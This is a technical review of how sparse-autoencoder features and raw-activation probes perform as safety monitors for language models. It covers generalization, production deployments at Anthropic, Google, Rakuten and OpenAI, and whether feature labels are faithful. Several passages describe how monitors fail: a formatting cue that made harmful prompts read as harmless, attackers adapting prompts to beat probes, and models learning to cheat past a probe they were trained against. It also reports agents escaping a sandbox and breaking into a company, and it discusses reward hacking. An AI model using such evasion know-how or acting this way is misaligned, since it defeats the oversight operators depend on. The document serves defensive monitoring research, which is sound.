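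Prompted probing takes more compute, because the model has to process the passage again with the question. It also changes what the model is doing, and Tillman and Mossing warn that a model trying to hide misbehaviour might react to the question, whereas an ordinary probe gives it nothing to react to. They mention informally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

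The transfer tests measured how well probes for harassment and violence trained on English passages worked on other languages, and how well such probes transferred between single messages and longer conversations. In two of the four cases, SAE probes transferred worse than raw probes that had the same score on familiar data. This happened when the probes were trained on English. Prompted probes transferred at least as well as ordinary raw probes in all four cases.

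"Worse" here means a larger loss from the shift, not necessarily a lower final score. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.94 in English and 0.86 in other languages, while a raw probe with the same number of labels scores 0.90 and 0.85. The SAE probe is better on both. But if more labels would raise the raw probe to 0.94 in English and 0.89 elsewhere, the SAE probe transfers worse than a raw probe with the same English score. The tests were also small, and the harassment test set had 522 passages before the researchers split it by language or format.

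### Toxic text in five languages

Gallifant and colleagues studied transfer between languages with a classifier of toxic text on Gemma 2 9B. They added up each feature over all tokens of a text and counted it as on if the total exceeded 1. The table compares SAE classifiers trained on the test language with SAE classifiers trained on English:

| Test language | F1, trained on same language | F1, trained on English | Overlap of top 20 features with English |
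|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.061 |

The classifiers transferred, but with a loss that ranged from 0.085 for Russian to 0.264 for Chinese. The overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. It was 0.237 for the English and Russian classifiers, which shared about eight of their top 20 features, and 0.061 for the English and Chinese classifiers, which shared about two.

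Transfer was better where the overlap was larger, and the order was the same on the instruction-tuned model. Measuring the overlap could help explain a failure to transfer, but it is less useful for predicting one, because finding the top features for Chinese requires labelled Chinese texts.

These figures don't show an advantage over raw activations. Gallifant and colleagues compared SAE classifiers with raw-activation probes at three layers of two models, with original and translated texts. The SAE classifiers had the higher macro-F1 in seven of the 12 comparisons, the raw probes in four, and they tied in one. The largest difference in either direction was 0.014, and the average was less than 0.001. The scores were this close even though the raw probes used only the last token and the SAE classifiers used the whole text.

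In a separate experiment with different amounts of training data, the same paper reports F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 for SAE features and 0.80 to 0.85 for raw activations. That advantage is hard to reconcile with the near-tie, though it might be specific to some combinations of languages. A raw probe with access to all tokens would be a better test.

### From Gemma 2 2B to 9B

Gallifant and colleagues also report transfer from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B instruction-tuned model. They gave questions to the 9B model and had GPT-4o-mini mark its answers as right or wrong. They then ran the same questions through the 2B model, extracted its SAE features, and trained a new classifier on them to predict the marks, rather than moving a finished monitor to the larger model.

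The 2B model's features did this almost as well as the 9B model's own features, and sometimes better. Since the 2B model doesn't receive the 9B model's activations, its features can only reflect the question and any text supplied with it. The classifier may have learned which questions are difficult or which passages contain misleading information. That could be useful to an operator who can't access the 9B model's activations, but it doesn't show what happened inside that model.

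The SAE features generally beat raw last-token probes on this task too, although the two again used different pooling. A text-only classifier would be a particularly important comparison here because the signal comes from the text.

Using one model to monitor another's output also works without SAE features. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes were trained to detect invented facts in one model's text. When they were tested on text from other models, their AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of their usual performance. As in the 2B experiment, the probe's backbone stayed the same, and only the source of the text or labels changed.

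### Anthropic's early bioweapons classifiers

Much of the hope that SAE probes will transfer better comes from preliminary work at Anthropic in 2024. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes on artificial prompts about biology and tested them on several other datasets. On prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw probe had 0.90. On prompts written by people, raw probes on Claude 3 Sonnet did slightly better than SAE probes.

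The researchers had trained the SAE on extra biology text, an advantage an off-the-shelf SAE wouldn't have. This improved results on all the datasets except the human-written one. A similar effect may occur with images. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that SAE features beat the original embeddings on unfamiliar images, and speculates that training the SAE on ImageNet images made the classes easier to fit.

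In the Anthropic work, the readable SAE probe had also learned a spurious cue. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or italic headings. The researchers wrote three endings that activated this feature and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE probe and the raw probe rated almost all of the resulting 900 prompts as harmless. Endings based on the raw probe's largest weights, mostly expressions of thanks, had far less effect on either probe.

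The researchers used the SAE to find a serious fault, but the fault still affected the SAE probe. When they removed the feature and retrained the probe, performance fell on most of the artificial datasets and stayed about the same on the human-written one. The artificial datasets therefore seem to have shared the cue. Some of the SAE probe's success on translated prompts could come from recognising the same accidental pattern in another language.

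### Answerable questions

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent advantage for either method in detecting "answerability", meaning whether a question can be answered from the given text or the model's general knowledge. The researchers trained probes on Gemma 2 using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. On held-out examples, raw probes reached an accuracy of about 0.9, and the best single SAE features reached about 0.8. Both used only the last token.

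They then tested the probes on four other datasets. At the later of two layers, the results depended heavily on the dataset:

- On equations, some of which contained an undefined variable, the raw probe and several SAE features did well.
- On another set of questions about passages, a few SAE features matched the raw probe.
- On yes-or-no questions, the SAE features did badly.
- On questions about celebrities and invented people, some SAE features did fairly well and the raw probe did badly.

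The celebrity result is the most encouraging for SAEs, but it comes from comparing several features with one kind of raw probe, so it may partly be luck. A developer would also need labels from the new dataset to tell which feature to use.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset directly, they found features with an accuracy above 0.8 on every one. Searching on SQuAD often missed these features. Combining up to five features raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't improve on the best single feature on the other datasets. Small changes in the wording of the SQuAD prompts made little difference, so the features seem to depend more on the type of question than on the template.

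The raw probes were unstable too. Their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely when the researchers trained them on ten different samples of SQuAD. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found that raw probes that detect invented claims were also uneven. Probes trained on one benchmark and tested on another had an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, although the training data included summaries. A developer can therefore infer little about a probe's performance on the next dataset from a single transfer score, whichever input the probe uses.

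### Reward hacking in fine-tuned models

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) uses SAE features to detect reward hacking in three families of models. Reward hacking means satisfying a grading rule while missing its purpose. A model might, for instance, fill an essay with the keywords a grader looks for.

They fine-tuned Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary instructions, on examples of reward hacking, and on mixtures of the two. For each model family, they trained SAEs and linear classifiers on activations from the two versions fine-tuned on only one kind of data, then tested them on the versions fine-tuned on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking. The monitor averaged its probabilities over all tokens in the answer and the model's last four layers. Its F1 scores on the unseen mixtures, measured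 against GPT-4o's verdicts, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

Wilhelm and colleagues show that their method works on three model families, with a new monitor for each, and that a monitor can transfer between fine-tuned versions of one model. They report no raw-probe baseline, so the study can't show whether SAE features helped. The F1 scores are also hard to interpret without the share of answers that GPT-4o judged to be hacks, because a monitor that flagged every answer would score well if that share were high.

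Another problem is that the training labels record which version of the model produced an activation, not whether a particular answer was a hack. The classifier may therefore detect traces of the fine-tuning data rather than hacking, and those traces would also grow stronger as the share of hacking examples increased. Comparing honest and hacked answers from the same version would show which it detects.

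The monitor is also less readable than you might expect from its use of an SAE, because it compresses the features into principal components, each a mixture of many features, before classification. An operator could convert the classifier's weights back into weights on individual features, but would generally get a long list instead of a few clear reasons.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies' tests on shifted data. "Winner" refers to these tests and not to performance on familiar data.

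| Study and task | Backbone | Pooling | Raw baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, harmful intent in new jailbreaks | Gemma 2 9B IT | Maximum or one fixed token | Strong, almost perfect | Raw |
| Tillman and Mossing, harassment and violence in new languages and formats | GPT-4o | SAE: maximum; raw: last token | Moderate, tuned but one token | Raw transfers better in 2 of 4 cases |
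| Gallifant and colleagues, toxicity across languages | Gemma 2 9B and 9B IT | SAE: sum; raw: last token | Weak, one token | Near-tie |
| Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, bioweapons | 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet | Maximum or last token | Weak when pooled | SAE on translated and encoded prompts, raw slightly on human-written ones |
| Heindrich and colleagues, answerability | Gemma 2, instruction-tuned | Last token | Moderate, tuned but unstable | Depends on dataset |
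| Wilhelm and colleagues, reward hacking | Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Mean of token probabilities | None | No comparison |

Pooling explains much of the SAE probes' success on familiar data. Tillman and Mossing found that taking the maximum over tokens was crucial for SAE features but made raw probes worse, so only their SAE probe could use evidence from the whole passage. Smith and colleagues gained little from pooling, probably because Gemma's activations at the token that ends the user's message already contained the evidence about harm.

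The benefit of pooling doesn't reliably carry over to unfamiliar data. The pooled SAE probes on GPT-4o still transferred worse from English. In the Anthropic study, pooling helped on artificial prompts, but using only the last token worked better on human-written ones. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues suggest that pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, which gives it more chances to fit peculiarities of the artificial data.

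The number of labels explains less. Smith and colleagues had about 4,000 training prompts and Heindrich and colleagues had 2,000, yet the first study clearly favoured raw probes and the second had mixed results. Gallifant and colleagues varied the amount of training data from 5% to 100%, and the gap between training on the test language and training on English stayed about the same. We would expect this if the loss comes from spurious or language-specific cues, which more English examples wouldn't remove.

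Weak baselines matter more, and *Grounding Probes* shows how easily a raw probe can look worse than it is. With the default penalty on large weights, compressing the activations to 512 principal components seemed necessary for good results. Once the researchers tuned the penalty, the full activations did about as well or slightly better. Tillman and Mossing did tune their raw probe, so this doesn't explain their result. But a better raw baseline, prompted probing, matched the SAE probe on familiar data with many labels and transferred more reliably to unfamiliar data.

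The two tests on shifted data from earlier comparisons don't change this conclusion. SAE probes often did worse than raw-activation probes on Kantamneni and colleagues' altered prompts. In Tatsat and Shater's one win for SAE features on BFCL, the features did no better than always answering "tool needed".

Anthropic's test on translated and encoded prompts therefore shows the clearest advantage for SAE features in language models on data unlike the training data, but it used a specialised SAE and a weak pooled baseline. A developer could check whether the advantage is real by removing the formatting cue from the training prompts and repeating the test with attention pooling for the probe on raw activations.

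## What monitors in production use

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports another advantage for SAE probes on unfamiliar data, this time in a commercial monitor. The monitor looks for personal data in messages to AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, so that Rakuten can filter it out before processing the messages further. Goodfire calls this the first known use of SAEs by a business to guard a language model. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, since its *Customer Stories* advertises a platform for understanding and monitoring models in production.

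### Personal data in messages to Rakuten's agents

The monitor runs a second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, over each message and classifies every token from that model's layer 12 activations. Goodfire calls this second model a sidecar. The SAE features therefore describe how Llama represents the customer's text, not what is happening inside the agent.

The probes could not be trained on customers' real personal data, so a language model wrote the training examples in English and Japanese. The probes had to distinguish names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from all other text. Goodfire then tested them on additional artificial text, artificial text that resembled Rakuten's traffic more closely, and real traffic, which varied more in format and length.

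The SAE probe was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The main raw probe used XGBoost, which also combines decision trees. Goodfire tried logistic regression too, but kept whichever classifier worked best on each input. It also tested attention probes and a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that classifies the text directly.

Recall mattered most, because a missed address would pass through the filter. The SAE probes had higher recall than the raw probes and the attention probes, and their recall dropped less on real traffic. The attention probes came closer than the tree-based raw probes, but still had lower recall than the SAE probes after an extensive search for better settings.

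In Goodfire's comparison, DeBERTa, a text classifier with no access to Llama's activations, found personal data at least as well as the SAE probes. They tied when a classifier had to mark exactly the right tokens of an address or name, and DeBERTa did better when marking at least half of them was enough.

Goodfire acknowledges that a fine-tuned model is sometimes the better choice. It prefers probes when a company expects its requirements to change, because engineers can add a new probe to the sidecar without affecting the existing ones. But this is also true of raw probes. The SAE's advantage in this deployment is its accuracy on real traffic. Goodfire says the features looked "very interpretable" in early investigations but reports no results on this. A random forest also doesn't give each feature a fixed weight that an operator could look up.

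### Why the SAE probes may have won

The Japanese messages may explain part of the advantage. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support Japanese, but Goodfire trained its SAE on a mixture that included Japanese web text. The SAE probe benefited from this unlabelled text and the raw probe did not. On artificial test data, SAE probes beat raw probes in Japanese and in the mixed setting, but not in English alone. The Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a larger dictionary, so the comparison between languages is rough. Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers also benefited from an SAE with extra training on biology.

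The type of classifier may matter as well. A decision tree tests one input at a time, such as whether a value is above 0.3. This suits SAE features better than raw coordinates, which seldom mean much on their own. The attention probes combine many coordinates at once, which may be why they came closer.

Goodfire suggests other reasons. The shift from artificial to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier studies, and the task labels single tokens instead of whole prompts. The dictionary is also fairly small, with eight features per coordinate, while earlier work mostly used 32. Goodfire expects larger dictionaries to split concepts into narrower features that transfer less well. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference, but they tested other tasks.

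SAE probes also generally did better when Goodfire corrupted between 1% and 50% of the labels, even in English. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no average gain under label noise, but they flipped yes-or-no labels. Goodfire swapped the label for one kind of personal data with another, such as name with address, so the labels still correctly marked which tokens were personal.

### What the probes cost to run

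At comparable accuracy, the Rakuten probe cost about a tenth as much as using GPT-5 Mini to find personal data, and about a five-hundredth as much as using Claude Opus 4.1. Goodfire says the saving applies equally to probes on raw activations, since most of it comes from using a small model.

The probe also scored far higher than Llama 3.1 8B when the model was prompted to find the data, with an F1 of 96% against 51%. Goodfire concludes that activations contain information that is hard to extract by prompting. However, the probe had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model hadn't, so that training may explain much of the difference.

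Reusing the activations of the model that answers the user is cheaper still, because there is no sidecar to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes Anthropic's filters, estimates the cost for a model with 27 billion parameters, 46 layers and 4,096 coordinates per activation. Each weight takes about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The same rule gives the cost of adding SAEs of the size Goodfire used, with 4,096 × 32,768 ≈ 134 million encoder weights each:

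| Component | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 8,192 |
| Linear probe on all 46 layers | 377,000 |
| SAE encoder for one layer | 268 million |
| SAE encoders for all 46 layers | 12.3 billion |
| Separate classifier with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion |
| The monitored model itself | 54 billion |

One SAE takes far more compute than the probe it feeds, but adds only about 0.5% to the compute the monitored model uses. On Rakuten's sidecar, it adds less than 2%. Compute is therefore a weak argument against using an SAE on a single layer.

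Compute overhead is a much stronger argument against running SAEs on every layer, which would add about 23%. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers had the same overhead, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* cites both this and too many refusals as reasons that version was hard to use in practice. Using fewer layers would reduce the overhead but also weaken detection. Anthropic's raw probe worked best with all the layers, letting through about 1.4% of attacks, and got worse as the researchers removed layers.

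Developers can save compute by calculating only the features the probe uses, as Mallagundla and Patel did to keep TopicScope small. This works if each feature has its own fixed threshold. Goodfire's SAE instead keeps the strongest features in a sequence, so it has to calculate every feature to find the strongest.

### Raw probes as a first filter

Anthropic uses its linear probe to screen exchanges. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 also rates the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic tested this on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting in December 2025, in a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of the total.

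Many false alarms are acceptable from a probe in this position, since an escalation uses some compute but doesn't interrupt the user. This suits Anthropic's probe. In tests on about 7,000 attempts by people to break the safeguards, it stopped more attacks than a small fine-tuned language model and almost as many as the larger Haiku 4.5 classifier, but it also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

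The savings come mostly from the first stage. In the version before, a small language model screened all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the system's cost, which was 27.8% of the cost of the previous generation. Replacing that model with a nearly free probe leaves 23% of the cost. The share of escalated traffic also fell from about 10% to 5.5%, which reduces the rest by almost half:

27.8% × 0.23 × 0.55 ≈ 3.5%

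This matches the 3.5% that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports for the final system. The probe also improves the verdict, because it shares fewer mistakes with the Haiku classifier than two fine-tuned language models share with each other.

OpenAI similarly monitors its training runs, evaluations and internal use of its coding agent, Codex. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, activation probes form the first layer. Other models then review the agent's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through the full transcript before a person steps in. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before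 the break-in. The replay tested all the layers together, so we can't tell how much the probes contributed. BusinessToday doesn't say whether the probes use raw activations or SAE features, and OpenAI's researchers have worked with both.

In both systems, the probe's alarm goes to another model before any person is involved, so nobody would read a list of feature labels at that stage. The list could help only later, when someone investigates a case the other models have escalated, and by then that person can also have the transcript and those models' findings.

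### Long prompts to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to identify because requests from people defending their own systems look very similar. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

The hardest shift for existing probes was from short prompts to long ones. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request score +5 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the average score is

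(10 × 5 − 30 × 1) / 40 = 0.5

and a threshold of 0 catches it. In a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the same ten tokens leave the average at about −0.99, and the probe misses them. Attention probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts.

The team's MultiMax probe first passes each activation through a small neural network. Several "heads" then score every token, and the probe adds up each head's highest score. In the example, a head's highest score is +5 however long the prompt is. Another design averages the scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so one odd token has less influence. Both designs take the maximum of a learned score, while the weak raw baseline in Anthropic's bioweapons study took the maximum of individual activation coordinates. None of the earlier comparisons tested SAE features against this kind of raw probe.

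Training on long prompts would have been the obvious fix, but it raised training costs more than tenfold. Goodfire avoids the problem at Rakuten by splitting messages into pieces of at most 128 tokens and running the sidecar on each. A monitor that reuses the main model's activations can't do this, because the main model processes the whole prompt at once.

The best Gemini probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when asked to classify the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In a combined system, the probe decides when its score is very low or very high, and Flash decides in between. This system made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. Consulting Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the margins of error are wide. None of these methods was very effective against attackers who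 keep adapting their prompts to the monitor.

The small neural network in the Gemini probes makes them harder to explain. If Anthropic had an SAE for every layer, it could split its linear probe's score exactly into SAE features and reconstruction error, but the same split would only be approximate for the Gemini probes.

### Monitors for reward hacking

Goodfire's more recent monitors don't seem to use SAEs. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes activation probes, the company's usual term for raw probes, and a direction in activation space that accompanies cheating. The researchers found this direction from simple, artificial code examples using difference-in-means, the method that did well in *AxBench*.

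They then searched internet text for the passages that most strongly activated the direction. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about a program that hid information it would need later to cheat at its task. Researchers use the same procedure to label SAE features. It gives an operator a readable description of the direction without a dictionary, though the description needs the same checks as any feature label.

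Goodfire reports that the probes catch cheating that language models miss when monitoring the agent's written reasoning, and that the probes generalize well beyond their training data. Across three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks, the share of runs that contained cheating ranged from 50% to 96%. A high F1 score would therefore prove little, as with Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor, because flagging every run would score 0.98 at the 96% rate. A developer would need to know how many honest runs the monitor flags.

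Goodfire has also used probes in training. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which models solved mathematics puzzles with access to a file of answers they were told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to look almost every time, so Goodfire used a probe to penalise looking. The models were about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones. A probe used this way is less reliable as a monitor afterwards, since the model may have learned to cheat in ways the probe doesn't detect.

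Reward hacking is a concept that a developer can name and give examples of before building the monitor. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs may be less effective for acting on such known concepts, but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. On this view, a developer who already knows what to look for should collect examples and train a probe. An SAE would be more useful before that, for finding other concepts the monitor should cover.

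### Why engineers might leave out an SAE

The Claude and Gemini systems are good evidence that raw probes are fast enough, and use little enough compute, to screen every exchange. They don't show whether SAE probes would have been less accurate, because neither team included one in its published comparisons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions SAE classifiers among related work but compares its raw probe with fine-tuned language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares raw probes with each other and with prompted language models.

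Engineers could have left out the SAE for reasons other than accuracy. With an SAE, each new version of the model may require more work than retraining a probe. That extra work has little benefit if a raw probe is already good enough to pass suspicious cases to a stronger classifier. Rakuten adopted SAE probes even though DeBERTa had matched or beaten them, so companies don't always choose the most accurate option.

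The teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind knew about SAEs. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the work on Anthropic's probe, had co-written one of the first papers on SAEs for language models. Four of the seven people who wrote *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* had also worked on the DeepMind study in which SAE probes transferred worse to new jailbreaks, and a fifth had co-written *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with Kantamneni. The teams may well have chosen raw probes because of those results, so their choice shouldn't count as separate evidence against SAEs.

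## Whether the features give a true account of the warning

An operator who accepts a less accurate monitor in exchange for feature labels needs those labels to explain the warnings correctly. Suppose a monitor warns that an agent is about to delete a customer's account, and the feature that added most to the score has the label "passwords and authentication". The operator could draw three conclusions from this:

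- The conversation is about passwords.
- The monitor raised the alarm because of this feature.
- The agent is about to delete the account because of what this feature represents.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, the customer may have asked for the deletion and mentioned a forgotten password in the same message. Mentioning the password would then activate the feature and set off the alarm, but the agent would delete the account even if the customer hadn't mentioned it.

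### Which test answers which question

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the label describe when the feature is active? | Use the label alone to predict the feature's activity on unseen texts, including near-misses |
| Does the feature drive the probe's score? | Set the feature to zero in the probe's input and recalculate the score |
| Does the feature drive the model's behaviour? | Remove the feature's contribution from the activation inside the model, let the model continue, and compare the result with removing other features |

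Tatsat and Shater's ablations can only show which features drive the probe's score, because the probe's output does not affect the model. A probe that relied on a spurious correlation in its training data would pass this test as easily as one that relied on the cause of the agent's behaviour.

Editing the model itself is more informative but easier to get wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that experimenters who replace an activation with an edited SAE reconstruction also remove the reconstruction error, and the model may behave differently for that reason alone. They can avoid this by subtracting only the feature's contribution, its activation f_i times its direction d_i, from the original activation:

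h′ = h − f_i d_i

Even a careful edit can mislead. It may change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Or it may remove a feature the model does use and change nothing, because the model has another route to the same answer.

### The features behind a truth probe

*Decodability is Not Causality* tests how the same features affect both a probe and the model. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was told to answer deceptively and replied "True" or "False" to statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements. The probe is a single direction at layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

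The experimenters ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction matches the probe's, and again by how strongly a tiny change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two top-16 lists shared only two features, and the two top-200 lists shared 22. The overlaps expected by chance are about 0.02 and 2.4, so the rankings are related, but their top features are mostly different.

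The experimenters then removed 16 features at a time from the activation and let the model answer:

| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Those that together best reproduce the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Those high on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Those most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Those the model is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.06 |
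| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved its score three times as much as the features high on both rankings, but changed half as many answers. An operator who tested only the probe would therefore misjudge which features most affect the model's answers.

The first row is more encouraging for SAEs. The experimenters chose these features by how active each one was as well as how well it matched the probe, and only three of them were among the 16 most aligned. Removing them changed almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which changed 18.1%. This supports listing features by how much they contributed to a score, as in the split of a raw probe's score, instead of by their weights alone. But the experimenters chose one set for all statements, and an operator would need a list for each warning.

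In the paper's headline result, features high on both rankings changed 27% of the answers, but that took 54 features. When the experimenters ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, features high on both rankings changed 12.2% of the answers, and an equal number that only the probe ranked highly changed 8.5%. The features high on both rankings still changed more answers, but the gap was much smaller.

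In one test with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. The paper takes this consistency as a sign that the features control the output. However, the imbalance is partly due to the model having originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements and "False" to only 90. The share of answers that changed was 12% for "True" and 4% for "False", a much smaller imbalance than 86 to four.

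Removing the features also didn't make the model more honest. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. An operator who saw these features beside a warning about deception would have been wrong to conclude that they caused the deception.

A single ablation can be hard to interpret. As the experimenters removed more of the features high on both rankings, the share of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126, because the last features removed pushed the answer in the opposite direction. So even when removing a large group of features has little effect, some features in the group may still strongly affect the answer.

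All these results come from one model, one layer and one SAE. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, offer broader evidence that features can affect a model's output. They argue that an operator can't learn what would change if a feature were absent from a label based on the texts that activate it. They use the model's weights to calculate which words a feature should make more likely. For about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, these words formed a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen".

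Liu and Deng removed 100 features that favoured a coherent group of words from each tested layer of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each with a feature of similar size that was active at the same token but favoured no coherent group. The features with a coherent group had the larger effect on the predicted word in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. They typically changed the word's score by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other features.

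This is good evidence for labels that describe a feature's effect on the next word. But Liu and Deng tested each feature on the text where it was most active, so its effect on an ordinary prompt is probably smaller. Making "password" more likely as the next word is also very different from making an agent change a password.

### A cheating probe whose signal the features missed

A raw probe's explanation can fail even at the simpler task of accounting for the score. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, for example, a probe on Qwen3-8B looks for cheating code that hardcodes the answers to visible tests. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's score margin, and the rest was in the reconstruction error.

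The experimenters removed the 50 features that best reproduced the probe's score. This changed 32.7% of the probe's verdicts when it ran on the SAE's reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it ran on the original activation, as it would in use. On the original activation, the largest change for any number of features was 4.5%, from removing the top 100.

An operator who tested the explanation only on the reconstruction would believe that these features caused a third of the verdicts, when the monitor in use hardly depended on them. The operator can avoid this mistake by measuring how much of the probe's margin the reconstruction preserves before showing feature labels beside the probe's warnings. *Decodability is Not Causality* recommends this check and treats the cheating probe as a case where its own method doesn't apply. The experiment didn't test whether the features influence the code the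 model writes.

An SAE probe avoids this fault because the features are its only input. If the features contain too little of the signal, the probe will miss more cheating instead of giving a misleading explanation for catching it.

### Readable labels from partly random SAEs

The labels also need testing, and a high average readability score is weaker evidence than it seems. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data with known features to show that an SAE can explain 71% of the variance and still miss most of those features. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect measures: whether people or models can label the features, whether single features predict a concept, and whether editing features changes facts in the model's answers.

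*Sanity Checks* asks whether these measures would reveal an SAE that had learned very little. It compares ordinary SAEs with three kinds that have random parts:

- With a frozen decoder, the features have fixed random directions, and the SAE learns only when to activate them.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start at random and can move by at most about 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.8).
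- With a frozen encoder, fixed random weights determine what each feature responds to, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the directions.

The table gives results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, on Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Predicting a concept, one feature | Predicting a concept, five features | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
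| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each of 200 features from the texts that activated it most. A second copy then used only the label to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the feature. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the SAE with the soft-frozen decoder, compared with 50% for guessing.

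*Sanity Checks* overstates its results in concluding that the random baselines match trained SAEs. Its main comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each measure, but no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. In the paper's significance tests, which used three training runs per SAE, the trained SAEs did better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for predicting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing facts.

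The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, since a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point can still have a learned part of length 0.6. But that learned part explains only some of the result. Requiring a cosine of 0.95, which limits the learned part to about 0.31, lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the one-feature prediction score only from 0.66 to 0.64.

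These baselines show that good scores don't prove an SAE has found the concepts the model uses. Each SAE had 73,728 features, so many that some will follow almost any concept by chance. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a related experiment in which SAEs trained on language models with random weights got similar scores in several settings, even though those models had learned nothing.

Individual labels can still be correct despite the baseline results. If a feature with a random direction is active on nearly all texts about passwords and on few others, "passwords" is a correct label. The operator can use that label to describe the conversation but not to infer how the model reached its decision. *Sanity Checks* presents its findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

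The label test is also easy to pass because the texts that don't activate the feature are chosen at random. Suppose a feature activates only on texts about password resets but is labelled "passwords". Few random texts mention passwords, so the label would still do well. A stricter test would add texts about choosing or storing passwords, which don't activate this feature.

### When a general feature goes silent

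A feature can fail to activate on an input that fits its label because a more specific feature activates in its place. Researchers call this absorption, and SAE training encourages it.

Suppose a model represents credentials by a direction c and SSH keys, a type of credential for logging in to servers, by an additional direction k. Both have length 1 and are perpendicular. A message about SSH keys then has the activation c + k, which an SAE can rebuild perfectly in two ways:

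| | "Credentials" feature | "SSH keys" feature | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1, with direction c | 1, with direction k | 2 |
| Absorption | 0 | 1.41, with direction (c + k)/1.41 | 1.41 |

Training penalises total activity, so it favours absorption. Absorption also helps an SAE with a fixed number of active features per token, because it frees a slot for another feature. The "credentials" feature can still activate on passwords and other credentials, so its top examples would not show the cases it misses.

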